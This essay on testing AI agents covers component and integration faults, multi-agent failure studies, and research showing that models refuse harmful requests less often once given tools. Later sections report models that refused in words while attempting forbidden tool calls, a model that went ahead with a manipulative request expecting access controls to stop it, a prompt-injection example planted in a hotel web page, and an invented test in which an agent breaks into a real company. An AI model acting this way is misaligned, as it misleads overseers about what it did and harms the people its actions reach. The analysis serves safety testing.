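Iterative development has also spread slowly. In 2025, GAO still described many weapon programmes as linear, and in 2026 it called OCX, the cancelled GPS control system, only partly iterative. The first portion of OCX arrived in 2017, but government testers did not connect the main portion to the rest of GPS until after July 2025. That early delivery therefore did little to reveal the problems they found in that later testing.

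## Where faults lie in AI agents built from models and tools

Developers can connect an AI model to a few tools in an afternoon, so they rarely wait years for their first integration, as the OCX programme did. Many have the opposite problem of testing mainly the finished agent. Kohl and colleagues surveyed the available testing tools and found almost none that tested below the level of the whole agent. When an agent fails, the fault may be in the model, in the software around it, or in how the two work together.

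### The parts of an agent and their tests

Most agents are built around a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and generates more text. Developers add other software around the model, called the *scaffold*, so that it can act. A *prompt* describes the model's task and lists the tools it may use. A *tool* is a program that the model can call, such as a web search or a database query. *Memory* stores earlier messages and results.

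A control loop connects these parts. It sends the prompt and the relevant memory to the model, which returns an answer or a tool call. If the model returns a tool call, the loop runs the tool, stores the result and sends the updated record back to the model. The loop should stop when the model returns its final answer or when it reaches a step limit. Some agents also hand parts of a task to other agents, which have their own prompts and tools.

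| Part | Example of a component test |
|---|---|
| Model | Give it 200 situations with a known best action and count how often it chooses that action |
| Prompt | Reword the user's request in several ways and check that the model still does the right thing |
| Tool | Call it directly with valid, invalid and missing inputs |
| Memory | Save a record, restart the software and read the record back |
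| Control loop | Replace the model with a script that requests the same tool forever, and check that the loop stops |
| Another agent | Send it a fixed message from a simulated colleague and check the reply |

A prompt can only be tested by running it through a model, so a prompt test is a small integration test. The same prompt can produce different answers, so a test of the model usually gives a success rate instead of a pass or a fail. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, suggest giving a code-writing model 100 descriptions of the same task, such as "sort a list" and "arrange list elements in order", and requiring at least 95 per cent of the resulting programs to work. They think ordinary software tests still suit the tools and the other conventional code.

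Ma and colleagues also write that many faults come from data passing between layers of the software, though they give no count. In their example, a formatting error in the outer software produces a wrong prompt, which causes the model to give a strange answer. The effects spread, but the fault itself is in one part, and a test of the outer software could catch it.

*Testing the Untestable?* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025) draws on reports by 99 students who built LLM applications in 21 teams. They most often tested their applications by exploring them by hand. Some teams wrote automated unit tests, and fewer wrote automated integration tests. Professionals may test more thoroughly, but the pattern fits Kohl and colleagues' survey.

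### When a better part makes a worse system

Engineers had trouble separating the parts of machine-learning systems long before they built agents. In 2015, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described several recurring problems. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) lists them as entanglement, hidden feedback loops, undeclared consumers and unstable data dependencies. *Entanglement* means that a trained model blends all its inputs, so changing one can alter the effect of the others. An *undeclared consumer* is a program that uses a model's output without the model's maintainers knowing, so they might break the program by improving the model.

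*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) measured such effects in a three-part system that captioned photographs. A detector listed words for what it recognised in the picture, a language model turned the words into 500 possible captions without seeing the picture, and a reranker chose the best caption.

For one picture, the detector wrongly included "computer" in its list. When the researchers corrected the list, the caption got worse. The language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so it wrote about a person instead.

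The language model had a weakness of its own that the detector's mistake had hidden, though the failure looks like an interaction fault. An engineer could have exposed the weakness by giving the language model the correct words and reading its captions. A repair may be right even if the system's score falls afterward.

Other captions were harder to diagnose. One mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had given "blender" a low score, the language model had used the word in an implausible sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence. Each component had performed somewhat poorly, and any of them could have prevented the error.

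To find out which part most needed work, Nushi and colleagues paid people online to correct each part's output, then ran the rest of the system on the corrected version. Before these corrections, people judged only 57.8 per cent of the system's captions for 1,000 pictures satisfactory. The system improved by 18 per cent when the detector's output was corrected, by 3 per cent when the language model's was, and by 27 per cent when the reranker's was. The designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker.

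These percentages don't show how faulty each part was. The people who corrected the reranker saw the picture and could choose from its ten best captions, while those who corrected the language model could only remove bad sentences without seeing the picture, so they had less chance to improve the result.

### Failures in teams of agents

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 traces, or records of what agents wrote and did during a run, from seven software frameworks for building agents. They studied 150 traces closely and identified 14 kinds of failure. The people who labelled these traces agreed well, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. An LLM labelled the full set (*The Ineliminable Anchor*, 2026).

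The 14 kinds of failure fall into three groups, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) briefly defines. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives each group's share in an analysis of just over 200 traces.

| Group | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent disobeys its task or role, or has no rule for when to stop | 42% |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent ignores a colleague's message, or the conversation starts again | 37% |
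| Checking the result | The agents check the result badly or not at all | 21% |

For the larger set of 1,642 traces, Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *LIDL*, put the share of design failures at 44.2 per cent.

The middle group is a poor guide to interaction faults because it includes faults in individual agents. An agent that ignores a clear message from another agent is itself at fault, and a developer could find this fault by sending it the same message in a test. The design group is just as mixed. A missing rule for when to stop is a design mistake, but an agent that disobeys a clear instruction may have a weak model.

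Cemri and colleagues argue that better models won't be enough to prevent all 14 kinds of failure. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their comparison with human organisations, which can fail badly even when their members are capable. The argument is plausible, but Cemri and colleagues compared GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, all released in 2024 or earlier. Running current models in the same frameworks would show how many of the failures remain.

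The kinds of failure also depend on how developers connect the agents. Cemri and colleagues' agents shared a workspace and a program that coordinated them, while *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep their information private. These agents can fail because none of them discovers that another has the ability it needs. This matches none of the 14 kinds of failure. According to the paper, some of the 14, such as losing the shared conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own record.

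*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes similar differences in three cases where agents had to estimate probabilities. When agents criticised one another's estimates, they talked a correct minority out of its view. When they worked in sequence, the later ones trusted weak evidence from the earlier ones and became too confident. When they had to reach a consensus, their estimates drifted towards the midpoint. These cases illustrate how the same kind of agent can fail differently under different arrangements, but three cases are too few to show how often this happens.

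### Faults in the software of agents

Unlike traces, which show failures, repair records show the faults that programmers corrected. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 385 of 13,602 closed problem reports and accepted code changes from 40 open-source agent projects. They sampled in proportion to the types of project and sorted the faults by where they occurred.

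| Class | Faults | Share of those classified |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and control | 86 | 23% |
| Context and memory | 67 | 18% |
| Tooling, integration and actuation | 62 | 17% |
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | 42% |

The classes add up to 370, not 385. Nearly half of the infrastructure faults (72) involved installing the software or the packages it depends on. Another 47 involved poor error handling, the weakness that Yuan and colleagues found behind most catastrophic failures in data-processing software.

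Shah and colleagues also sorted the faults by root cause, and about 65 per cent of the 361 causes they counted involve something on the other side of a boundary. These comprise 101 mismatches in data format, 79 changes in outside packages, 42 unstable connections to models and 12 changes in other outside services. The table alone could suggest that only 17 per cent of the faults arose where parts meet.

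The 65 per cent figure, in turn, overstates the share of interaction faults. In the Haystack framework, for example, one function returned nothing when the calling code expected a pair of values. If the function's specification promised a pair, testing the function alone would have caught the fault.

Faults caused by outside changes differ from most of the faults in rockets and weapons because they can appear in software that once worked. For example, OpenAI updated the program that developers use to reach its models, and AutoGen's requests failed because the new version no longer accepted the framework's setting for limiting waiting time. Component and integration tests could both have passed the day before the update. To catch faults like this, developers have to repeat the integration test whenever either side changes.

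*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) examines teams of agents, using 944 closed reports selected from 22,848 across 21 projects. Problems with coordinating and running the agents were the largest class, at 22.0 per cent, followed by memory and state at 14.7 per cent. Problems with tools made up 9.2 per cent, integration with outside components 6.7 per cent and the model itself 1.6 per cent. Requests for new features, which aren't faults, made up 13.2 per cent.

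Rehman and colleagues conclude that most of the problems in their largest class come from weak coordination between agents rather than limitations in individual agents. But they had removed reports that concerned only one agent, so their sample was bound to favour coordination problems. The study shows which coordination problems developers report, but not how common these are compared with faults in the parts.

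The filtering may also have removed too many reports. In a random trial sample of 500 reports, the researchers judged 102 to be about teams of agents. At that rate, the full collection would have contained about 4,700 such reports, roughly five times as many as they kept.

A fault can be hard to classify even with the full text of its report. In one report from the CrewAI project, a manager agent sent structured data to a tool that expected plain text. Rehman and colleagues use it as an example of a coordination problem in their introduction and of a tool problem in their results. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the fault lies between the agent and the tool.

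### Whether agents bring new kinds of fault

Shah and colleagues claim that failures in agent systems differ fundamentally from those in traditional software. *LOGICHUNTER* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) disagrees about agent frameworks. It argues that they introduce no fundamentally new class of low-level defect, because programmers write them as ordinary software and make the usual mistakes, such as faulty logic, wrong parameters and incompatible versions.

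Shah and colleagues' own data give Long and colleagues considerable support, because the two most common root causes, mismatched data and changing packages, are old problems. Data mismatches were also the largest group in Tang and colleagues' study of failures between cloud programs.

Long and colleagues limit their claim to frameworks, noting that an agent's planning and choice of tools mostly take place in the applications that developers build with a framework. In Shah and colleagues' sample, 234 of the 385 faults came from frameworks and only 37 from applications. A sample with more applications might contain more faults that involve a model's judgement.

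Tan and colleagues collected 146 faults from 105 code collections and 16 agent systems, all arising where ordinary software uses an LLM. They describe four of the faults in detail.

| What happened | The fault | A test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A user asked an agent what it could do, and it searched the web | No prompt told it how to describe itself | Ask the assembled agent the question |
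| A model provider rejected a request | The software included an unsupported field when a list of tool results was empty | Give the software an empty list and compare its request with the provider's rules |
| A program could not load any of its tool sets | It tried to load all of them, including some whose packages the user had not installed | Load one tool set on a computer without the other packages |
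| An application did not start | Its configuration file omitted a required package | Install it on a clean computer |

The tests in the last column are a judgement about these cases, not a result from Tan and colleagues. Only the missing prompt needs a real model to reveal it, since the other three are conventional faults that developers could find without one. Tan and colleagues chose all 146 faults because they arose in the use of LLMs, so their collection can't show what share of all agent faults arise that way.

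They also found error messages can be misleading. For the empty list, the message pointed to where the software contacted the model, although the mistake was in the handling of the tool's results. A developer who relied on the message might have blamed the provider.

Long and colleagues' own tests suggest that earlier testing could catch more of the conventional faults. They wrote a program that generates valid but unusual inputs for a framework, and used an LLM with access to the documentation and code to decide whether the results were wrong. The tests found 40 unknown bugs that existing tests had missed in three widely used frameworks, LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI. The developers had confirmed 30 of them and fixed 26 when the paper appeared.

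### What problem reports leave out

Problem reports omit most faults that programmers fix before release, just as AT&T's records omitted faults that engineers fixed before formal testing. A high share of connection faults may therefore only mean that developers test connections less. Shah and colleagues also sampled accepted code changes, which may add some faults that programmers noticed themselves, but not those they fixed before sharing the code.

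The reports also omit faults that nobody notices. Most people can tell when a program won't install, but an agent that misreads a table may give a wrong answer that looks right. Bajaj classed 53 per cent of 36 public AI incidents as silent, meaning the systems' own monitoring did not detect them. Bajaj is an independent researcher who worked alone with a small sample, so the percentage is only a rough indication. If silent faults are common, installation faults will look more important in problem reports than they are in use.

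Users also tend to report a problem to whoever they think can fix it. Someone whose agent reasons badly may change the model or reword the prompt without telling the framework's developers. This could partly explain why only 1.6 per cent of Rehman and colleagues' reports concerned the model.

Despite these gaps, the reports are good evidence that certain kinds of fault reach released software, and they often explain the mechanism. But they seldom show whether an earlier test could have found the fault.

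### Twenty steps at 98 per cent

A poor result for a whole agent can look like evidence of an interaction fault when it isn't. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the agent performs each step correctly 98 per cent of the time. If errors are independent and the agent never repairs one, its chance of completing the task is:

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

The agent fails a third of its tasks, even though each step works 98 per cent of the time and no two parts are mismatched. The failure rate rises quickly as tasks get longer.

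| Success at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

If the developers wanted 98 per cent of the 20-step tasks to succeed, they should have required about 99.9 per cent success at each step. If every part of the agent meets a 98 per cent requirement, the fault is in the requirement, and the developers could have found it with simple arithmetic.

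An agent's errors at different steps are often not independent. The agent will complete 98 per cent of 20-step tasks if the same 2 per cent confuse it at every step, but only 60 per cent if each step fails on a different 2 per cent. If it notices and corrects half of its errors, its success rate at each step rises to 99 per cent, and it completes 82 per cent of tasks, assuming the remaining errors are independent.

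The success rate at each step may also fall during a task. Kohl and colleagues cite research showing that agents perform worse in longer conversations. If the rate falls from 98 to 96 per cent after the tenth step, the agent will complete 54 per cent of tasks instead of 67 per cent.

Developers can use the calculation as a benchmark. If they have measured a 98 per cent success rate for each step and then test the agent on 100 tasks, chance alone could easily produce any result between about 58 and 76 per cent. A result of 40 per cent would need another explanation, but it wouldn't prove that two parts were mismatched. The developers may have tested each step with tidy inputs, while in a real task each step receives whatever the previous one produced.

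### Experiments that separate the causes

To learn whether a part or a connection is at fault, developers can change one part and keep the rest the same. But swapping only the model may lead them to the wrong conclusion, so it's better to try each model in each scaffold, as in this invented example of task success rates.

| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 70% |
| Model 2 | 75% | 50% |

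Model 2 did better than model 1 in scaffold A but worse in scaffold B, so developers who each used only one scaffold could disagree about which model was better. The reversal suggests that model 2 and scaffold B don't fit together. If model 2 had done better in both scaffolds, model 1 would probably have been the weaker part. The developers need enough runs to rule out chance, and they would still have to find the mismatch.

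Rehman and colleagues give an example of such a mismatch. The Flowise project let several agents send messages in a row, but the provider of the Claude models rejected these requests because it required user and assistant messages to alternate. An experiment that replaced another model with Claude in that scaffold would have recorded failures unrelated to Claude's ability.

Developers can also replace a part with something whose behaviour they control. If the agent still fails when a script supplies perfect model responses, the model isn't the only problem. Nushi and colleagues similarly used people to supply better outputs. They recommend correcting parts together as well as one at a time, because two entangled parts may improve the result only when both are correct.

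*Counterfactual replay* applies this idea to a single failure. Researchers rerun a failed task with one step corrected and see whether the agent succeeds. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes AgenTracer, a program whose developers used such replays and deliberately inserted faults to train a model to identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. Replay is less helpful when the fault lies between parts. In the drone example, converting feet to metres in either the sensor or the flight computer would have prevented the crash, so each replay would seem to place the fault in a different part.

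In *fault injection*, testers cause a fault on purpose and watch how the rest of the system responds, as Boeing did in its 777 laboratory. Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026) used it to compare control loops in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*. They gave each loop the same 100 tasks with the same faults, such as tools that did not respond in time or returned outdated information.

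A loop that tried again completed 94.5 per cent of tasks, and one that made a new plan from the start completed 93.8 per cent. Suresh Babu and Agrawal's own loop, which guessed the type of fault, chose a suitable remedy and checked the result, completed 98.8 per cent. With only one recovery attempt allowed, the three loops completed 85.3, 88.2 and 94.0 per cent respectively.

Since the tasks and faults were the same, the differences must come from the loops. The same broken tool can cause a failed task in one agent and a short delay in another. A developer could reasonably repair either the tool or the loop, and a fault study would probably record the fault in whichever the developer repaired.

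The size of the improvement is less certain. Suresh Babu and Agrawal chose the faults and designed the loop that handled them best. Their main experiment used simple, predictable tools and no live model, although they ran a smaller check with a live one. They also decided how often each fault occurred, so their success rates don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use.

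## Whether a model's safety results hold once it becomes an agent

Suresh Babu and Agrawal measured whether agents complete their tasks. Developers also need to know whether an agent will refuse tasks it should refuse. They often test this on the model alone, by sending it harmful requests in conversation and counting how often it declines. A company that connects the model to a database or a web browser may then assume that the agent will decline the same requests.

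*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar et al., 2025), an early study, gave reason to doubt that a model's safety results hold once it becomes an agent. It tested a browser agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. According to *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), the agent pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours when people had rewritten the prompts, although it refused the same requests in chat. Several studies from 2026 have compared newer models with and without tools. Most also found a gap, but its size varies widely.

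### The same request in chat and with tools

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested eight open-weight (publicly downloadable) models. They took harmful tasks from a public benchmark and presented each one in several ways. In one version, the model answered in text. In another, they showed it the relevant tools but told it to reply in ordinary prose. In a third, they told it to use the tools. The table shows how often four of the models refused.

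| Model | Text only | Tools visible, told to reply in prose | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

All eight models refused less often when told to use tools, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Their chat results were a poor guide to which would do worst. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B had almost identical refusal rates in chat, but as agents, one refused eight times as often as the other.

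Much of the drop occurred as soon as the tools were visible, before anyone told the model to use them. Describing the model as an agent in the system prompt, without giving it tools, had little consistent effect. Rodríguez and colleagues could still tell from the models' internal activity whether a request was harmful. The models seem to have detected the harm with and without tools, but needed stronger signs of it before refusing when tools were present.

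Some of the gap may come from how Rodríguez and colleagues measured it. The instructions differed between versions, and a program checked the tool calls while another AI model judged the text answers. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning where possible, so a model that thinks longer before acting might behave differently.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, looked at individual requests instead of overall rates. They gave five open-weight models matched requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, with and without tools. They counted a tool call as unsafe if it broke a fixed rule, such as asking for protected health data.

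| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool calls, all harmful requests | Unsafe tool calls, requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |

The last column is only slightly lower than the column before it, whereas it would be close to zero if a refusal in chat were a good sign of how the agent would act. Qwen3-14B made an unsafe call for 54 per cent of all the harmful requests and 52 per cent of those it had refused in chat, so the chat test barely predicted what it would do with tools.

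Command R's low figures are weak evidence that it is safe, because it may seldom use tools. It called a tool for only 11 per cent of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The versions with tools also mentioned specific tools by name, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having tools.

### Refusing in words while acting

A model can also refuse a request and carry it out in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six leading models from early 2026 with simulated tools, mostly using requests designed to get around the models' safety training. When instructions encouraged OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to use its tools, it refused in its final message in 266 runs, but it had attempted a forbidden tool call in 211 of them, or 79 per cent. The share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7 per cent. Explicit safety instructions reduced the number of such cases, but 219 remained across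 the six models, about 5 per cent of the runs with those instructions.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a similar pattern in seven models that could call a retrieval tool. About a third of their harmful calls came with a written refusal in the same turn.

A tester who read only the written answers would count all of these as successes. In Cartagena and Teixeira's study, some of the models may have fetched the forbidden records and then declined to pass them on. That is better than revealing the records, but if the tool had transferred money instead, a refusal afterward would not have prevented the transfer.

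These failures involve a model and its tools together, but they can be found without a finished product. Cartagena and Teixeira's 17,496 planned runs cost about $120 in fees and used simulated tools that returned invented data. A developer could run such a test before any customer builds an agent on the model. Many of the failures are therefore escaped faults, which a small, early integration test could have caught.

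### When adding tools makes little difference

Not every scaffold weakens a model's refusals. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, put four OpenAI models into five scaffolds built for scientific work. They sent each combination 50 harmful chemistry requests, three times each, and counted a request as a failure if any of the three answers was harmful. The table shows the change from the model's failure rate without a scaffold, in percentage points.

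| Scaffold | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

On its own, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to 2 per cent of the requests. That rate rose to 72 per cent in the DrugAgent scaffold but did not change in another scaffold, STELLA. GPT-6-Luna was no worse in DrugAgent than on its own, so the failure depended on the combination of GPT-5.2 and DrugAgent.

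These requests were direct, but Lee and colleagues also tried an automated attacker that reworded each request based on the model's previous answers. GPT-6-Luna failed on 2 per cent of requests alone, and on between 8 and 30 per cent in the five scaffolds. GPT-5.5's failure rate rose from 2 per cent to between 38 and 60 per cent. GPT-5.2 already failed on 56 per cent alone, and one scaffold reduced that rate by 20 percentage points. A developer who tested GPT-6-Luna only with direct requests would have wrongly concluded that the scaffolds were harmless.

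Lee and colleagues don't know which part of a scaffold makes the difference. It could be the instructions, the extra context, the tools or the repeated calls to the model. They would have to remove these one at a time to find out.

Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, found a smaller but more consistent effect. They tested 11 models that handle both images and text, giving them tools to enlarge part of an image, read its text, label its contents or run code. With tools, every model more often failed to refuse on all three benchmarks. The increase averaged 5.7 points and ranged from 2.3 for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo.

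One experiment suggests that the tools' output was not the main cause. Takehi and colleagues replaced the enlarging tool with a fake one that returned the original picture, and the failure rate hardly changed (34.2 per cent, against 34.0 for the real tool). They suspect that a long series of tool results weakens the influence of the original request. When they repeated the request and the picture just before the final answer, failures fell by 7.6 per cent.

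Failures were also more common in runs with more tool calls, but this is weaker evidence. A model that is going to refuse has no need to call tools, so helping may lead to the tool calls instead of the other way round.

### When a tool's output contains instructions

A harmful request can come from the material an agent reads as well as from the user. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare hotels, and one hotel's web page includes an instruction for AI agents to recommend that hotel whatever its price. The agent should treat the instruction as part of the page, but the model receives both the user's request and the page as text and may obey both.

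A search tool works correctly when it returns a web page as written, even if the page contains a stranger's instructions. The model may also have passed every test of following instructions and refusing harmful requests. The weakness appears when the page reaches the model, which may treat the stranger's text as instructions to follow. A similar error occurred on Ariane 5, when its computer treated diagnostic data as flight data.

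Testing a model only in conversation doesn't show how it handles text from tools, because all the text comes from the tester. Checking the format of a tool's output doesn't help much either, since a dangerous sentence can be valid text. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers can't list an agent's inputs beforehand, because it chooses what to look up while it is running. If it consults different sources each time, testers may also struggle to tell whether a changed result came from the condition they varied or from something the agent read.

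Testers can still plant instructions in simulated web pages and see what the agent does. As with the drone's simulated height sensor, the result depends on whether they think of the right input, and an attacker can keep trying other inputs after the test ends.

### Agents that produce each other's inputs

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and asked which of their assumptions fail for AI agents in military command. One of these is composability, the assumption that tests of the parts are a guide to the whole. In an ordinary system, engineers define the interface between two parts before building them and can test each part against it. The interface between two agents consists of what the first agent writes and how the second interprets it. It exists only when the system runs, so engineers can't define it and test it in advance.

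They describe four ways in which this can defeat tests of single agents.

*Emergence* means that the assembled agents do something that nobody can trace to one of them.

*Joint inconsistency* means that each agent's work is valid alone but the results contradict one another. In one invented scenario, one agent plans supplies, another plans a strike and a third plans intelligence collection. Each plan is sound, so a reviewer who saw only one would find nothing wrong, but the plans assume different timelines and different positions for the same forces.

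In *propagation*, an error passes from agent to agent and is treated as more certain each time. For instance, if the first agent reports that a bridge is probably intact, the second may write that it is intact, and the third may send trucks across it. Whether the error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself.

*Configuration*, the arrangement of the agents, can affect the outcome as much as the choice of agents, so testing the model covers only part of what determines the result.

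Memory adds to the problem, because an agent that keeps notes differs somewhat from the one that was tested. In another scenario, a system maintains a picture of ships at sea, mixing what it observed with what it inferred, and passes it from one watch officer to the next. The system's behaviour may change as the notes accumulate, but the usual rules don't require a new test because nobody has installed a new version of the software.

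Developers can specify part of the interface between agents. They can require every message to have fixed fields, including units, dates and a level of confidence. They could also prevent some inconsistencies among the three planners by giving them all the same written list of positions and times. But fixed fields can't guarantee that the second agent will understand a free-text explanation as the first one meant it.

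Richard and colleagues argue from a review of methods, and their scenarios are illustrations rather than trials. They think testers can still support narrower claims, for example that an agent is fit for one defined role, or that a separate program checks its most dangerous actions before they take effect.

### How noisy a test of the whole can be

If tests of single agents are a poor guide, developers could test the whole team instead. Richard and colleagues warn that these tests may be inconclusive, because results can vary too much from run to run. They cite *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026), a study of whether agents do better when warned about earlier failures.

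Kaliyev and Maryanskyy tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 simulated customer-service tasks, with two attempts at each. They compared a design that warned the model during the task about earlier failures with one that gave no warnings. On the first attempt there were no earlier failures to report, so the two designs worked identically and should have scored the same. Their scores differed by 10 percentage points, but when the researchers repeated the whole experiment, the difference was zero.

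Another pair of designs differed by 18 points in the first experiment, a statistically significant difference. In the second, the difference was 3 points in the other direction. If the researchers had run the experiment only once, they could have published an improvement that did not exist.

They then looked at ten published results for designs that coordinate agents or give them feedback. Seven of the reported improvements were smaller than 12 points, the upper limit of their estimate for the two equivalent designs. An eighth was between 12 and 15 points, and 15 was roughly the upper limit for the noisiest pair.

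Kaliyev and Maryanskyy measured the noise for one model on one set of tasks, whereas the published results, from eight papers, used other models, tasks and measures. Their finding therefore doesn't show that the seven effects were smaller than the systems' own run-to-run variation, which is how Richard and colleagues interpret it. In a smaller trial with airline tasks, the difference between equivalent designs was about zero. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call their comparison "not a verdict", and any of the seven improvements could be real.

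Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's benchmark has 114 tasks, but they calculate that showing an improvement from 50 to 60 per cent takes about 388 tasks for each design, or 249 if both designs attempt the same tasks.

Rare safety failures are even harder to detect than failures to complete a task. If an agent takes a forbidden action once in every 1,000 tasks on average, a test of 100 tasks has less than a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. Developers would need to run about 3,000 tasks for a 95 per cent chance.

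The same caution applies to the studies of refusal, but more to some results than to others. With 50 requests, each is worth 2 points, so the increase of 2 to 4 points with CACTUS and three of Lee and colleagues' models amounts to one or two requests. DrugAgent's 70 points amount to 35 requests, far too many to dismiss as noise. Lee and colleagues ran their automated attacker only once for each combination, so the exact rates are uncertain. Takehi and colleagues' average increase is small, but it appeared in all 11 models and their analysis covered more than 100,000 responses.

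### When an evaluation goes wrong

Even the companies that build the most advanced models have trouble evaluating them. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed failures in their evaluation programmes. The incidents involved cyber capabilities, but Richard and colleagues see them as signs that AI testing in general is still largely improvised and has little basis in engineering standards.

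It can be hard to say which part of a failed evaluation was at fault. In an invented example, testers ask an agent to break into a simulated company. A mistake in the set-up leaves the agent connected to the internet, and it breaks into a real company instead.

The open connection was a fault in the environment. The model's share of the fault is harder to judge, because the testers wanted it to break into something. But a model that checked whether its target was in scope, and stopped when unsure, would have done no harm even with the connection open. The testers could therefore have prevented the break-in by correcting either the environment or the model, just as either drone company could have converted the units.

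If the testers ran many agents that could read one another's messages, some of the trouble might also come from connecting them. Testing one agent alone could show whether it would be willing to attack a real company, but not what it would do after reading all the other agents' messages.

### Whether better models and stricter permissions would be enough

People who favour component tests could reply that both remedies apply to single parts. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests in any setting, and they can write a permission system that blocks dangerous tool calls regardless of how the model was trained. They can test each separately.

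Some evidence supports the first remedy. GPT-6-Luna withstood direct requests in scaffolds that had badly weakened GPT-5.2. *Before Retrieval Begins* also found that training models to refuse in text sometimes made them refuse harmful tool calls, but the pilot was small and the training did not work cleanly on every model.

Takehi and colleagues' results show how uneven the benefit can be. The table gives the share of harmful requests that successive versions of two models failed to refuse.

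| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 39.4% | 42.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.6% | 41.0% |

Google's newer Gemini improved by about 8 points both with and without tools. The newer Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, improved by almost 9 points without tools but by only about 1 point with them. Anyone who tested the two Kimi models only without tools would have expected the newer one to be a much safer agent. A newer model can be a safer agent, but developers have to test it with tools to find out.

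Cartagena and Teixeira tested the second remedy by adding a program that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' output. Under ordinary instructions, the program reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, by 6 to 31 points. It had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, though the experiment could have missed a change of less than about 10 points.

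One run shows how the two remedies can undermine each other. Claude recognised that a user was trying to manipulate it, but decided to go ahead and "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". It then tried to read four passwords and keys, and the controls blocked it. But a company might leave out such controls because the model had done well in its safety tests, and the model could then go ahead on the assumption that they were in place.

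Permission systems also have trouble with actions that are harmless individually but harmful together. Cartagena and Teixeira cite research in which attackers combined harmless tool calls into harmful sequences, with a success rate above 90 per cent. The same problem can arise with several well-behaved models. If someone splits a harmful job into innocent-looking questions and sends each to a different model, every model may answer correctly by its own standards, because none receives a request it should refuse.

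The context of an action can matter as much as the sequence of actions. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, an agent is allowed to reassign military units. Moving a maintenance unit between two support areas is routine, but moving the unit that protects the main force an hour before an attack leaves that force exposed. The agent is permitted to make both moves with the same tool. The permission system would need access to the battle plan to distinguish them, so its developers would have another interface to specify and test.
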